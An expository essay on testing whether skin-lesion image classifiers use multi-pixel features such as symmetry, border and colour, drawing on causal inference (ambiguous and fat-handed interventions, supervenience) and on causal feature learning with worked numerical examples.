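# Intervening on image features that are computed from many pixels

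## What a feature computed from many pixels is

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score for each category on a fixed list. Given a close-up of a mole, it might return one score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another for nevus, a harmless mole. Dermatologists make the same judgement partly from properties such as the lesion's symmetry or the variety of its colours. A clinic that wants to rely on the classifier has reason to ask whether its scores depend on those properties too. An obvious test is to change one property, such as symmetry, and see whether the scores change. But symmetry is computed from thousands of pixels at once, so it has no location in the picture. Such a quantity is called a multi-pixel feature, written φ(x) for an image x.

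### What a classifier computes, and what it means to use a feature

The input is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in a grey-level picture and three (red, green, blue) in a colour picture. A colour photograph of 600 by 450 pixels is 810,000 numbers. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler reduce everything else to two functions. A training function takes a set of labelled pictures and returns the weights, the program's adjustable numbers. An inference function takes those weights and a new picture and returns the scores.

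A neural network computes its inference function in many small steps. Each unit, a neuron or a channel, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. A channel repeats this calculation at every position in the picture. Reimers, Runge and Denzler built a network with a single channel to tell noisy images of a box from noisy images of a cross. The network slides six weights across the picture, one for each pixel in a 3 by 2 patch, adds a seventh number to the weighted sum and keeps the largest result. A positive output means "box" and a negative output means "cross".

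No classifier of this sort receives "symmetry" as an input, so the statement that it uses symmetry needs a definition. Reimers, Runge and Denzler call a feature relevant if it causes the prediction, meaning that the inference function in effect takes the feature as one of its arguments, whatever its inner workings. This is a claim about the whole function, so a single picture cannot settle it. They accept that the definition does not distinguish between features that determine each other. A function of x³ is also a function of x, and no method can or should determine which one the program "really" uses. Similarly, for perfectly round lesions, saying that the classifier uses the area is the same as saying that it uses the diameter.

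### The ABCD rule and four formulas

The features that researchers most often ask about in skin images come from a scoring rule made for humans to use. Wilhelm Stolz and colleagues derived the ABCD rule of dermatoscopy from a statistical analysis of lesions with known diagnoses, and *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues, 1994) tested it on new patients. The doctor looks through a dermatoscope, a hand-held lens that magnifies about tenfold, and scores asymmetry, border, colour and differential structure (such as dots, streaks and pigment networks). The rule classifies a lesion as melanoma if the weighted sum of these scores is above 5.45. One melanoma in the paper scored 2, 3, 5 and 4, which gives 2 × 1.3 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7.4.

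The rule put 64 of 69 melanomas above the threshold and 93 of 103 nevi below it. These figures cover only lesions that someone had decided to remove. Nachbar and colleagues excluded the many that the dermatoscope immediately showed to be harmless. Asymmetry weighs heavily in the sum, since one point of it adds 1.3 while the border can add at most 0.8. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that Stolz's group found asymmetry about both axes in 96% of melanomas and 24% of benign lesions.

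To test a classifier, we need these properties as numbers that can be computed. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues automated the scores as follows.

| | What the dermatologist scores | Points | Weight | Automated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | asymmetry about two perpendicular axes | 0–2 | 1.3 | number of perpendicular axes about which the outline is almost symmetric |
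| B | eighths of the border where the pigment stops abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 | 4πA/P² |
| C | how many of six colours appear | 1–6 | 0.5 | how many of six colour ranges contain at least one lesion pixel |
| D | how many of five structures appear | 1–5 | 0.5 | how many of five (partly different) structures the labels of a public dataset record |

Formulas for shape and colour start from a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the lesion. HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 lesion images, comes with such masks. Let N be the number of pixels in the image, A the number of pixels in the lesion, and P the length of the lesion's border in pixel widths.

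The simplest feature is the area as a fraction of the image, A/N. Reimers, Runge and Denzler use the same quantity for objects in everyday photographs.

Grey-level variance measures how much the brightness differs within the lesion. It is (1/A) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)², where the sum runs over the lesion's A pixels, gᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and ḡ is the mean brightness. Colour variance is calculated the same way, separately for red, green and blue. *Proposal of the CAD System for Melanoma Detection Using Reconfigurable Computing* describes a lesion by nine numbers, six of which are the means and variances of the three colour channels. Variance differs from the dermatologist's colour count. A lesion that is half light brown and half black has two colours and a large variance. Adding a few specks of four other colours would triple the count but might hardly change the variance.

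The border index is 4πA/P². A disc of radius r has A = πr² and P = 2πr, so its index is exactly 1, the highest value any shape can reach. A square has π/4, about 0.79, and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide has 0.50. Doubling a shape's width and height multiplies both A and P² by four and leaves the index alone. For this reason Reimers, Penzel and colleagues can say that their border feature carries no information about area, whereas the plain border length would. (The border has to follow a smoothed outline. If one counts the edges of pixels instead, a disc has as long a border as the square around it, and its index drops to 0.62.)

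The index has little to do with the B of the dermatoscopic rule, which scores how sharp the border is. A round lesion has an index near 1 whether its edge is sharp or blurred, but the dermatologist gives it eight points if the edge is sharp all the way round and none if it is blurred. The index is closer to the B of an older ABCD rule for the naked eye, in which B means an irregular border and D a diameter above 6 mm. *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry, color variegation* attributes that rule to a New York University group, which proposed it in 1985. The claim that a classifier uses "the border" therefore means different things depending on whether someone computed the border's sharpness or its irregularity.

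To compute the asymmetry score, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues flip the lesion's mask across a line and divide the number of pixels that both the original and flipped masks cover by the number that at least one of them covers. They try axes at every whole degree, call the lesion symmetric about an axis if this overlap exceeds 0.9, and take the largest number of mutually perpendicular axes that pass, which is zero, one or two. A lesion of 1,000 pixels passes if at least 948 of them land on the lesion again after the flip. Despite its name, the score counts axes of symmetry, so a disc gets 2, whereas Nachbar and colleagues would give it 0. The score uses only the lesion's outline, while the clinical score also compares colours and structures on the two sides of each axis, as dermoscopedia's *ABCD rule* explains.

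### Features that are a region or a unit

Some features are easier to isolate. Many pictures from SONIC, a study of nevi in children, show large coloured patches on the skin next to the lesion. In the archive that Reimers, Penzel and colleagues used, every picture with a patch shows a benign lesion, so a classifier could use the patches as a shortcut. A patch is a region, so one can draw a line around it and paint skin over it, which one cannot do with a lesion's asymmetry. Of the twelve features that Reimers, Penzel and colleagues examined, only the patches can be outlined and painted over in this way.

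In the box-and-cross network, one feature is the best match, anywhere in the picture, with the single 3 by 2 pattern that the weights encode. This feature is the activation of the network's only channel, so an experimenter can read and overwrite it inside the network. But in a network with millions of weights, there is often no known unit that computes the area or symmetry of a lesion.

### Confounding and the do-operator

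Observing that a feature varies with a classifier's output doesn't show that the classifier uses the feature. A melanoma score could tend to be high for asymmetric lesions even if the classifier doesn't use asymmetry. The box-and-cross network shows how this can happen. Seven different 3 by 2 patterns occur in every box and in no cross, and the network's weights match just one of them. Yet across the test images, each of the seven, taken alone, accounts for at least 97.8% of the variance in the output. The other six patterns correlate with the output because the class of the image determines both whether the patterns are present and what the network outputs.

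This is called confounding. A common cause of a feature and the output makes them vary together even if the model does not use the feature. Confounding is an old problem in the social sciences, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so comparing participants with everyone else overstates the programme's effect.

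A structural causal model makes the distinction between intervening and observing exact. It has an equation for each variable that determines the variable's value from other variables and chance. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and, as Wang and colleagues put it, keeps all the other equations unchanged. Observing that X = x only selects the cases in which X has that value, and leaves all the equations as they were.

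In a small invented example, half of 200 lesions are melanomas and the other half are nevi. A melanoma is asymmetric with probability 0.9 and, independently, has high colour variance with probability 0.9. For a nevus, both probabilities are 0.2. The classifier outputs "melanoma" exactly when the colour variance is high, so it does not use asymmetry.

On average 110 lesions are asymmetric (90 melanomas and 20 nevi), and 85 of them have a high colour variance, so the classifier calls 77% of the asymmetric lesions melanoma. It calls 25 of the 90 symmetric lesions melanoma, or 28%. Asymmetry has no effect on the classifier's output, but an observer who knew only these two percentages would conclude that it matters a great deal. Under do(asymmetric), the equation for asymmetry is removed and everything else is unchanged. All 200 lesions are then asymmetric, their colour variance is the same as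 before, and the classifier calls 110 of them melanoma, or 55%. It also calls 55% melanoma under do(symmetric), so the intervention correctly shows no effect.

Whether a feature is a cause depends on the output. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses the example of a barometer. Its needle predicts the weather but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle does not bring sunshine. However, seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

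### Pixels constitute a feature

The small model wrongly gives asymmetry its own equation, as if asymmetry were separate from the pixels and could be set directly. In a real picture, asymmetry is defined as the result of applying the flipping procedure to the pixels. Replacing that result with a constant would declare the lesion symmetric without changing the picture. The classifier receives only the picture, so it would return the same scores as before.

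According to Chalupka and colleagues, pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. If one thing causes another, it must be possible to manipulate the two independently, at least to some extent. For example, air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but a finger can also push the needle without changing the pressure. A lesion's symmetry, however, cannot be altered without changing at least one pixel.

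Philosophers call this pattern supervenience. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, defines it to mean that two things cannot differ in one respect without differing in another, usually with the understanding that the reverse does not hold. David Lewis's standard illustration, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a dot-matrix picture, which may be symmetrical or cluttered but consists only of dots and gaps. Bennett objects that supervenience states only that one level constrains another, not why. This is a serious gap for minds and brains, but for a multi-pixel feature, the formula that computes it from the pixels explains the constraint.

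A picture of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to show how pixels constitute features. Suppose the lesion is a square of 3 by 3 pixels, all with brightness 0.2. Its area is 0.09, its variance 0, its border index 0.79 (nine pixels, with a border of 12 pixel edges) and its asymmetry score 2. Adding one pixel of brightness 0.4 just above the middle of the square's top row raises the area to 0.10 and the variance to 0.0036. The border grows to 14 pixel edges, which lowers the index to 0.64. The lesion still matches its left-right flip exactly, but it overlaps its top-bottom flip in only 9 of 11 pixels, an overlap of 0.82, so the asymmetry score falls to 1. None of these four changes caused another. All four features changed because their formulas take the added pixel as an input.

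Chalupka and colleagues distinguish two operations. The first, man(I = i), replaces the picture with another picture i and changes nothing outside it, such as the patient's actual diagnosis. With a classifier, this only requires feeding it a different file. The second, do(C = c), sets a feature C to the value c. It can only be done through the first, by finding a picture in which C has the value c and the model's other causal variables keep the values they had. Chalupka and colleagues note that features, unlike smoking and lung cancer, can occupy the same pixels, as average brightness and the presence of a shape do, and that in some cases no such picture exists. In other cases many pictures meet the description, and the classifier may give them different scores.

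## Why the same change to a feature can be made by many different edits

A common way to find out what a classifier responds to is to cover part of a picture, for instance with a box of noise, and record how much the score changes. Reimers and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the box-and-cross network, argue that this approach does not work for a property such as a lesion's symmetry. Their brief argument leaves one step unstated.

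If no known neuron computes a lesion's symmetry, an experimenter can change the symmetry only by changing pixels. Symmetry can't be removed by painting over one region, so making a symmetric lesion asymmetric means replacing a significant part of the picture. This also changes the lesion's area, mean colour, colour variance, the length and shape of its border, and many other properties. There are infinitely many ways to make the lesion asymmetric, and they can affect these other properties differently. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the result of the experiment will depend on which way the experimenter chose.

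How much of the picture has to change depends on the formula for symmetry. The automated score uses an overlap threshold of 0.9, so changing about 5% of a round lesion's pixels can be enough to lower it. The argument still holds, because even a small edit has side effects. A digital picture has finitely many pixels and brightness levels, so "infinitely many" is a slight exaggeration, but there are far too many edits to try them all.

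If the classifier's output depended only on the symmetry score, every edit that produced the same score would produce the same output. The results can differ between these edits only if the classifier also responds to at least one other property that the edits change differently. The experimenter does not know in advance what else the classifier responds to, which is usually why they are running the experiment.

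### One disc and two edits

Suppose a white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has a black disc of radius 20 in the middle. The picture's symmetry score is 2, and the instruction is to set it to 1.

Edit A cuts the disc in half and paints one half white. Edit B replaces the disc with a half-disc of the same area, which requires a radius of 28.3. A half-disc matches its mirror image perfectly across the perpendicular bisector of its straight edge. Across a line parallel to that edge, the overlap is at best 0.69. Both edits therefore give the instructed score of 1.

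Suppose the model's output depends only on the length of the lesion's border and rises by 0.01 for each pixel of length.

| | Area | Border length | Border index | Symmetry score | Grey-level variance of the whole image | Change in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original disc | 1,257 | 125.7 | 1 | 2 | 0.110 | – |
| Edit A: half of the disc | 628 | 102.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.059 | −0.23 |
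| Edit B: half-disc of the original area | 1,257 | 145.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.110 | +0.20 |

If the output is a melanoma score, an experimenter who made only edit A would report that losing symmetry lowers the score, and one who made only edit B would report that losing symmetry raises it. Both would have measured the output correctly, but their conclusions would be wrong because this model does not use symmetry.

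Other answers are possible too, because half-discs of every size have a symmetry score of 1 but change the output by different amounts. A tiny one lowers the output by almost 1.26, and one whose straight edge spans the picture's width raises it by 1.31. A half-disc of radius 24.4 has the same border length as the original disc and leaves the output unchanged.

The choice of edit also matters for other models, as the variance column shows. In a picture that contains only black (0) and white (1), the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of black pixels. The variance depends only on the black area, so it falls by almost half under edit A and stays the same under edit B. If a model responded to image-wide variance, its output would change under edit A but not under edit B.

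Agreement between two edits would not prove that symmetry was responsible either. Every half-disc has a border index of 0.75, whatever its size, so the output of a model that depended only on the border index would change by the same amount under A and B. An experimenter could detect this by testing an equilateral triangle, which also has a symmetry score of 1 but has a border index of 0.60, so the model's output would change by a different amount.

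### Why properties change together

Area, border length and the other features change along with symmetry for different reasons. The reason for each determines whether a better edit could change symmetry without changing that feature.

Some properties are tied together by definition, as x and x³ are. For example, if all pictures are the same size, a region's area in pixels determines its area as a fraction of the picture. Any edit that changes one also changes the other. An edit doesn't have to separate them, because both measure the same quantity and so neither change is a side effect of the other.

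Definitions can also tie three quantities together. Any two of the area A, the border length P and the border index 4πA/P² fix the third, so which properties an edit changes depends on which two the experimenter tracks. Edit B keeps the area and lengthens the border. It changes only the border length if the experimenter tracks area and border length, only the index if they track area and index, and both if they track border length and index. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, makes the general point that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are in the model. An instruction to change only the border is therefore incomplete unless it lists the properties that have to stay the same.

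Geometry links properties less tightly. Every closed outline with border length P and area A satisfies P² ≥ 4πA, with equality only for a disc. This is the isoperimetric inequality, and it is also why the border index cannot exceed 1. A disc's area therefore cannot grow while its border length stays fixed, but it can shrink, for instance if one flattens the disc into an ellipse with the same border length. Any change to a disc's shape must lengthen its border or reduce its area, so no edit of the disc could have lowered the symmetry score while keeping both fixed.

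But a disc is the extreme case. A rectangle of 44.4 by 28.3 pixels has the same area and border length as the half-disc in edit B, and its symmetry score is 2. Replacing the rectangle with the half-disc lowers the score to 1 without changing the area, border length or border index. Whether a side effect is geometrically unavoidable therefore depends on the starting picture.

Other properties merely occur together in the data. In the SONIC pictures, for example, coloured patches appear with benign lesions, but no shape or formula requires this, so one could paint a patch next to a melanoma. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, found that all the skin-lesion classifiers he examined relied heavily on such incidental variables, particularly the patches and the patient's age. Age is harder to edit than the patches because it is not computed from the pixels. One can only alter signs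 of age visible in the skin, and there is again more than one way to do that.

An edit can always break a link that exists only in the data, but the resulting picture is unlike any the classifier saw in training. The classifier's response may therefore be poor evidence of how it treats ordinary pictures.

### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulations

Philosophers of science described this problem well before anyone applied it to image classifiers. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines argued that how one sets a variable to a value often matters, especially when the variable is a function of other variables. Most theories of causal inference assume that it doesn't matter, as long as one sets only that variable.

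One invented example is total cholesterol. Of the two main kinds of cholesterol in blood, LDL causes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are high.

| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 40% (total: low) | 80% (total: medium) |
| HDL high | 10% (total: medium) | 30% (total: high) |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium may produce a heart disease risk of 10%, if only HDL is high, or 80%, if only LDL is high. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the average risk is 48%, so the same instruction can leave the risk far below or well above average. Observing people would not help the doctor choose. Among those whose total is already medium, 61% have heart disease. This matches neither intervention because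 the group includes both kinds of patient, and more of them have high LDL than high HDL.

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value given to the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect. Setting total cholesterol does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL, and in the same way, setting a picture's symmetry score does not determine its pixels.

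When a manipulation can be carried out in several ways, Spirtes and Scheines consider three ways to report its effect: giving the whole range of possible effects, weighting them by how probable each underlying change is, or replying "can't tell". All three are defensible. They call it misleading to give one possible effect without mentioning the others, which is what a randomised trial would do. If every patient in the treatment group took the same drug, the trial would measure the effect of that drug's particular mixture of changes, but its results would not show that another drug could have done the reverse. Similarly, applying edit A to ten thousand lesions would give a very precise average for edit A without showing that another edit could have the opposite effect.

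Their second example changes the numbers so that the ambiguity disappears. The risk is now 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium one and 80% for a high one, regardless of which kind of cholesterol makes up the total. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, even though there are still two ways to do it. Yet it has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which strikes 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. An intervention can therefore be ambiguous for one outcome and unambiguous for another. By the same reasoning, an edit of symmetry could have a definite effect on a classifier's melanoma score and an indefinite one on its nevus score. (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt build the unambiguous case into their definition of a visual feature.)

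Reimers and colleagues make recognisably the same argument as Spirtes and Scheines, though they do not cite them. Someone who edits a picture does have one advantage over the researchers in the cholesterol example, who do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. The person editing the picture knows the value of every pixel before and after the edit, so they can at least state exactly what they did.

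### Fat-handed interventions

Researchers have also studied interventions that change more than they should. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, credits Kevin Kelly with the name "fat-hand" for them, after a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others. A fat-hand intervention on X affects the outcome Y by a route that does not pass through X. If that route runs through a measurable variable Z, the experimenter can still check whether X and Y are associated among cases with the same value of Z. If the intervention affects Y directly, Scheines thinks causal inference is impossible.

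With both ambiguous and fat-handed interventions, two experiments that set X to the same value get different results, but Dong (2022) argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the two problems call for different remedies. In his main example, the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that reducing obesity through exercise and reducing it through diet would lead to different death rates, and that researchers who want to inform policy should therefore study exercise and diet instead of obesity. Dong objects that exercise may prolong life in ways unrelated to body fat. If so, obesity could have a definite effect on mortality, and the two experiments would give different results only because each adds its own side effect. One could then try to measure the side effects and subtract them.

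Total cholesterol consists of HDL and LDL, so they are not a separate path whose effect could be subtracted. Changing the total while holding HDL fixed means changing LDL. In such cases, Dong advises considering whether to replace the variable with its components.

Edits of symmetry have both problems. The loss of area in edit A is a fat-handed side effect, because the symmetry score does not measure size and edit B changes the score without changing the area. But even when the area is held constant, a half-disc and an equilateral triangle are two ways of having a score of 1, just as high LDL and high HDL are two ways of having medium total cholesterol. Holding the whole outline constant as well would prevent any change in symmetry.

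Switching to components is less attractive here than it is for cholesterol, because the components of the picture are its 10,000 pixels. Setting one of them is an unambiguous intervention, but dermatologists don't want to know the effect of a single pixel. Dong himself warns that finer variables are harder to measure and support less general claims. An analogue of Hernán and Taubman's advice would be to report the effect of the edit ("removing half of the lesion lowers the score by 0.23") and make no claim about symmetry, which is safe but answers a narrower question.

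A stricter reading of the definitions would rule out all interventions on multi-pixel features. Under the philosopher James Woodward's widely used definition, an intervention on X may not affect Y except through X. But any edit of symmetry changes pixels, which also affect the model's output. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that this problem arises for every property that supervenes on others, as symmetry supervenes on pixels (recounted in Baetu, *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*). It would be impossible to intervene on such a property alone, and so to show that it causes anything.

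In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. He thinks it makes no sense to hold the base of a property fixed while testing the property itself. Baetu rejects this solution, arguing that an experiment cannot distinguish between rival explanations if it leaves a possible confounder uncontrolled.

Image features seem to need something like Woodward's rule, because without it area, symmetry and colour variance could never count as causes of a classifier's output. But the rule permits only the change in the pixels, not the change in area under edit A, because the symmetry score is not computed from the area. Baetu's worry about rival explanations also still applies, since a single edit does not show whether symmetry or some other function of the same pixels made the output change.

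### Whether the smallest edit removes the ambiguity

One could try to remove the ambiguity by choosing, from all the edits that give the feature the required value, the one that changes the picture least. This rule resembles David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. As Woodward (2007) summarises it, "if C were to occur, E would occur" is true, very roughly, if some possible world in which both occur is closer to the actual world than any in which C occurs without E. The rule needs a way to measure the distance between two pictures, just as Lewis's account needs criteria for closeness between worlds.

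The obvious measure of an edit's size is the number of pixels it changes. Cutting a slot 4 pixels wide and 16 deep into the disc's edge removes about 64 of its 1,257 pixels and lowers its symmetry score from 2 to 1. The disc is still symmetric about the line down the middle of the slot, but the overlap across the perpendicular axis falls just below 0.9. The slot also lengthens the border by about 32 pixels, so the model output that depends on border length rises by 0.32, a larger change than either A or B caused, from a far smaller edit. A slot 8 pixels wide and about 8 deep removes the same number of pixels but raises that output by only 0.15, so there is no single smallest edit even when the measure is fixed.

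Other measures of an edit's size favour other edits. If size is the largest change to any single pixel, the slots and edit A are the same size, because they all turn some pixels from black to white. The rule then gives no basis for choosing between an edit that raises the output and one that lowers it. If size is the farthest that any point of the outline moves, the slots are large edits. A smaller edit by this measure is to add eleven shallow waves around the edge, which depart from the circle by at most 1.5 pixels. They also bring the score down to 1, and they raise the output by about 0.2. There is no better reason to use one of these measures for skin lesions than another.

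Even a small change to an image can have large side effects on the model. Reimers describes adversarial examples, in which carefully calculated noise, too faint for a person to see, changes a classifier's prediction. The noise alters no property that a human would consider relevant. A tiny edit may therefore affect the output for reasons unrelated to the feature it was meant to change.

Finally, the smallest edit may produce an unrealistic image. For example, it may make a round lesion asymmetric by cutting a narrow slot in it, but real asymmetric lesions don't look like that, and a dermatologist who asks about asymmetry doesn't have such a slot in mind. Restricting the rule to edits that produce realistic lesions would exclude the slots, but it requires a standard for what real lesions look like. If the standard comes from a collection of photographs in which asymmetric lesions with few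 colours are rare, such lesions may count as unrealistic. An edit that meets the standard may then add colours along with the asymmetry.

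## Features defined by their effect on the model

The two edits of the disc gave opposite results because the experimenter chose a feature, symmetry, before looking for its effect. Chalupka and colleagues instead start from a behaviour, such as a classifier's output or a person's answer to a question, and sort all possible pictures by their effect on it. They define the feature as whatever distinguishes the resulting groups.

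### Sorting pictures by their effect

Let T be a behaviour that either occurs (T = 1) or does not (T = 0). An experimenter presents picture i to the system, which is the operation man(I = i), and records how often T occurs. Two pictures i and j belong to the same causal class if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

The causal partition divides all pictures into classes, with each picture in exactly one class. The visual cause C is the variable whose value is a picture's class. Like area or symmetry, C is a function of the pixels.

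The model whose output rises by 0.01 per pixel of border length is a simple case. Its output is a number rather than a probability, but one can sort pictures by it in the same way. The disc of radius 20 and the half-disc of radius 24.4 have different symmetry scores but belong to the same class because their borders are equally long. Edits A and B produced pictures with the same symmetry score but in different classes. The visual cause of this model's output is the border length, so any edit that sets it to 102.8 pixels lowers the output by 0.23.

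For every visual cause C, all pictures with C = c have the same effect on T, because pictures are given the same value only if their effects are the same. An intervention do(C = c) is therefore unambiguous, and an experiment on one picture in a class predicts the effect of all the others. This is guaranteed only for the behaviour used to define the classes.

In the first cholesterol example, all four combinations of HDL and LDL carry different risks, so grouping them doesn't help. In the second, the method would find three classes, one for each level of total cholesterol.

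### Observed pictures and the Causal Coarsening Theorem

When the system is a person or an animal, records of past behaviour are easier to get than experimental results. These records give a second grouping, the observational partition, in which two pictures i and j belong together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). Confounding can make this partition differ from the causal partition.

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of bars. A hidden coin toss H₁ decides whether a picture contains a vertical bar, and a second toss H₂ decides whether it contains a horizontal one. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. Heads on H₁ also makes it more likely, whatever the picture shows.

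| Picture | Probability of T in the records | Probability of T when an experimenter presents the picture |
|---|---|---|
| no bar | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| vertical bar only | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| both bars | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the records, a vertical bar always means that H₁ was heads. When an experimenter chooses the picture, H₁ is still a fair coin, so a picture without a horizontal bar leads to T with probability (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30, whether or not it has a vertical bar. The vertical bar is the better predictor in the records: T occurs in 70% of cases with one and 25% of cases without, compared with 65% and 30% for the horizontal bar. Yet drawing a vertical bar does not change the probability of T. Chalupka and colleagues use the term "spurious correlate" for a variable like this, which separates the observational classes within a causal class.

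There are four observational classes and two causal ones. Each observational class lies entirely within one causal class, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. If the experimenter knows this in advance, four experiments are enough. The experimenter tests one picture from each observational class and merges the classes that give the same result. Without the grouping, the experimenter would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels.

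The Causal Coarsening Theorem is meant to justify this shortcut in general. According to the theorem, almost all probability distributions that produce a given observational partition also produce a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, as a line has zero area within a square. Chalupka and colleagues give examples of them. The bars example becomes an exception if the probability for "vertical bar only" changes from 0.50 to 0.40. Pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar then look alike in the records, although their effects are 0.25 and 0.65.

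A case with two pictures casts doubt on the theorem in this form. Suppose a hidden fair coin shows heads in 80% of the cases with picture i and 20% of those with picture j. Picture i leads to T with probability 0.5 whatever the coin shows, and picture j leads to T with probability a after heads and b after tails. In the observational data, T is equally probable given either picture whenever 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.5, which holds along a line of values that includes a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Presenting j by intervention leads to T with probability (a + b)/2, which is 0.65 for those values. On that line, it equals i's probability of 0.5 only at a = b = 0.5. So almost none of the distributions that put i and j in one observational class also put them in one causal class.

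The statement does hold across all distributions if the observational partition is not fixed, as Kinney and Watson (2020) restate it in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*. But it then guarantees little, because in almost all distributions every picture has a different probability and so forms its own class. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) themselves write in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* that the conditions for non-trivial groupings, taken strictly, are a measure-zero event. Kinney and Watson add that such results matter only to someone who accepts this way of measuring how common a distribution is.

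The shortcut works for the bars because the system treats two pictures with the same bars alike and the pictures come with the same values of H₁, so they have equal probabilities in the records. A researcher who uses the shortcut elsewhere has to assume that equal probabilities have a similar explanation and are not a coincidence. Statisticians call a similar assumption faithfulness, and Chalupka and colleagues compare their theorem to it.

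### The manipulator function

Once the classes are known, one would like to move a picture from one to another. The manipulator function takes a picture and a desired class and returns the most similar picture in that class. Chalupka and colleagues learn it in a loop:

1. Train a neural network to predict the effect of a picture, using pictures whose effect is known. If there are only records, test one picture from each observational class and assign its result to the whole class.
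2. Choose some pictures at random and give each a target class other than its own.
3. For each of them, search for a new picture that makes a weighted sum of two quantities small: the gap between the effect that the network predicts and the target effect, and the distance from the original picture.
4. Present the new pictures to the real system and record what it does.
5. Add them to the training data with their true effects and return to step 1.

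The fourth step is essential because the search in step 3 tends to find images that the network gets wrong. If the network wrongly predicts that a few grey pixels produce the behaviour, the search will add those pixels, because doing so changes the image less than drawing a bar. The mistake shows up in the system's response, and retraining corrects it. Chalupka and colleagues compare the procedure to training a classifier to withstand adversarial examples.

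They first tried it on computer-generated pictures of bars, with random noise in about 3% of the pixels and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. In the first round, almost 40% of the edits failed to change the behaviour as intended. By the twentieth, 6% failed, and the edits changed fewer irrelevant pixels. The trained manipulator added and removed horizontal bars but left vertical ones unchanged, even though vertical bars were strongly correlated with the behaviour. This shows that the method can find a cause its designers planted when the cause is a simple shape and the simulated system returns a response to every query.

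In the second experiment, the behaviour was a person's judgement that a picture shows a particular digit, such as a seven. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one per digit, each on 2,500 examples of its digit and 2,500 of other digits. They then used each network to edit 1,000 pictures, aiming to turn its digit into something else or something else into its digit. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 200 people labelled 250 edited pictures each, typing a digit or a question mark. Every picture received five labels, and the majority decided whether it showed the target digit.

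The edits succeeded more often over the rounds, but they also grew larger, whereas for the bars their size had stayed almost constant. People do not see a nine as a zero until whole strokes have changed. One round took 50,000 human judgements for ten categories of small grey pictures. The experiment also did not test whether the method can separate causes from spurious correlates. People had assigned the MNIST labels by looking at the pictures, so the data were already experimental.

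In both experiments, an edit could change more than the visual cause. The search does not check whether the spurious correlate changes, and Chalupka and colleagues describe choosing the closest picture as a heuristic for keeping other properties the same. Any extra changes don't alter the effect on T, because every picture in the target class has the same effect, but they matter to someone inspecting the edit to learn what the cause is.

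### Classifiers and the collapse into the output

The theory is easier to apply to a classifier than to a person, but less informative. A classifier's only input is the image, so no hidden variable can influence its output except through the image. If the classifier is deterministic, the observational and causal partitions are identical, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem is not needed.

But if T is the label that such a classifier assigns, the only two causal classes are the pictures it labels melanoma and those it labels nevus. If T is a score with many decimal places, there is one class for each score. In both cases, the visual cause is just the classifier's output. Setting the visual cause to "melanoma" means showing the classifier any picture that it labels melanoma, so the result is known without an experiment.

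The digit experiment has the same structure, since on this definition whatever people report as a seven is what causes them to report a seven. Its edited pictures are still informative because one can see which strokes changed people's reports. This depended on the annotators, whose reports were not distorted by the faint patterns that caused the networks to make errors. When the classifier is itself the system under study, no annotators correct for such patterns. Faint noise that changes the classifier's output has the desired effect, so the manipulator may correctly return an adversarial example from which a dermatologist learns nothing.

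A visual cause may also be something people have no word for. If a classifier's score were the border length plus a multiple of the colour variance, each class would include both lesions with long borders and uniform colour and lesions with short borders and varied colour. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) acknowledges that the classes may be barely coarser than the pixels, if at all.

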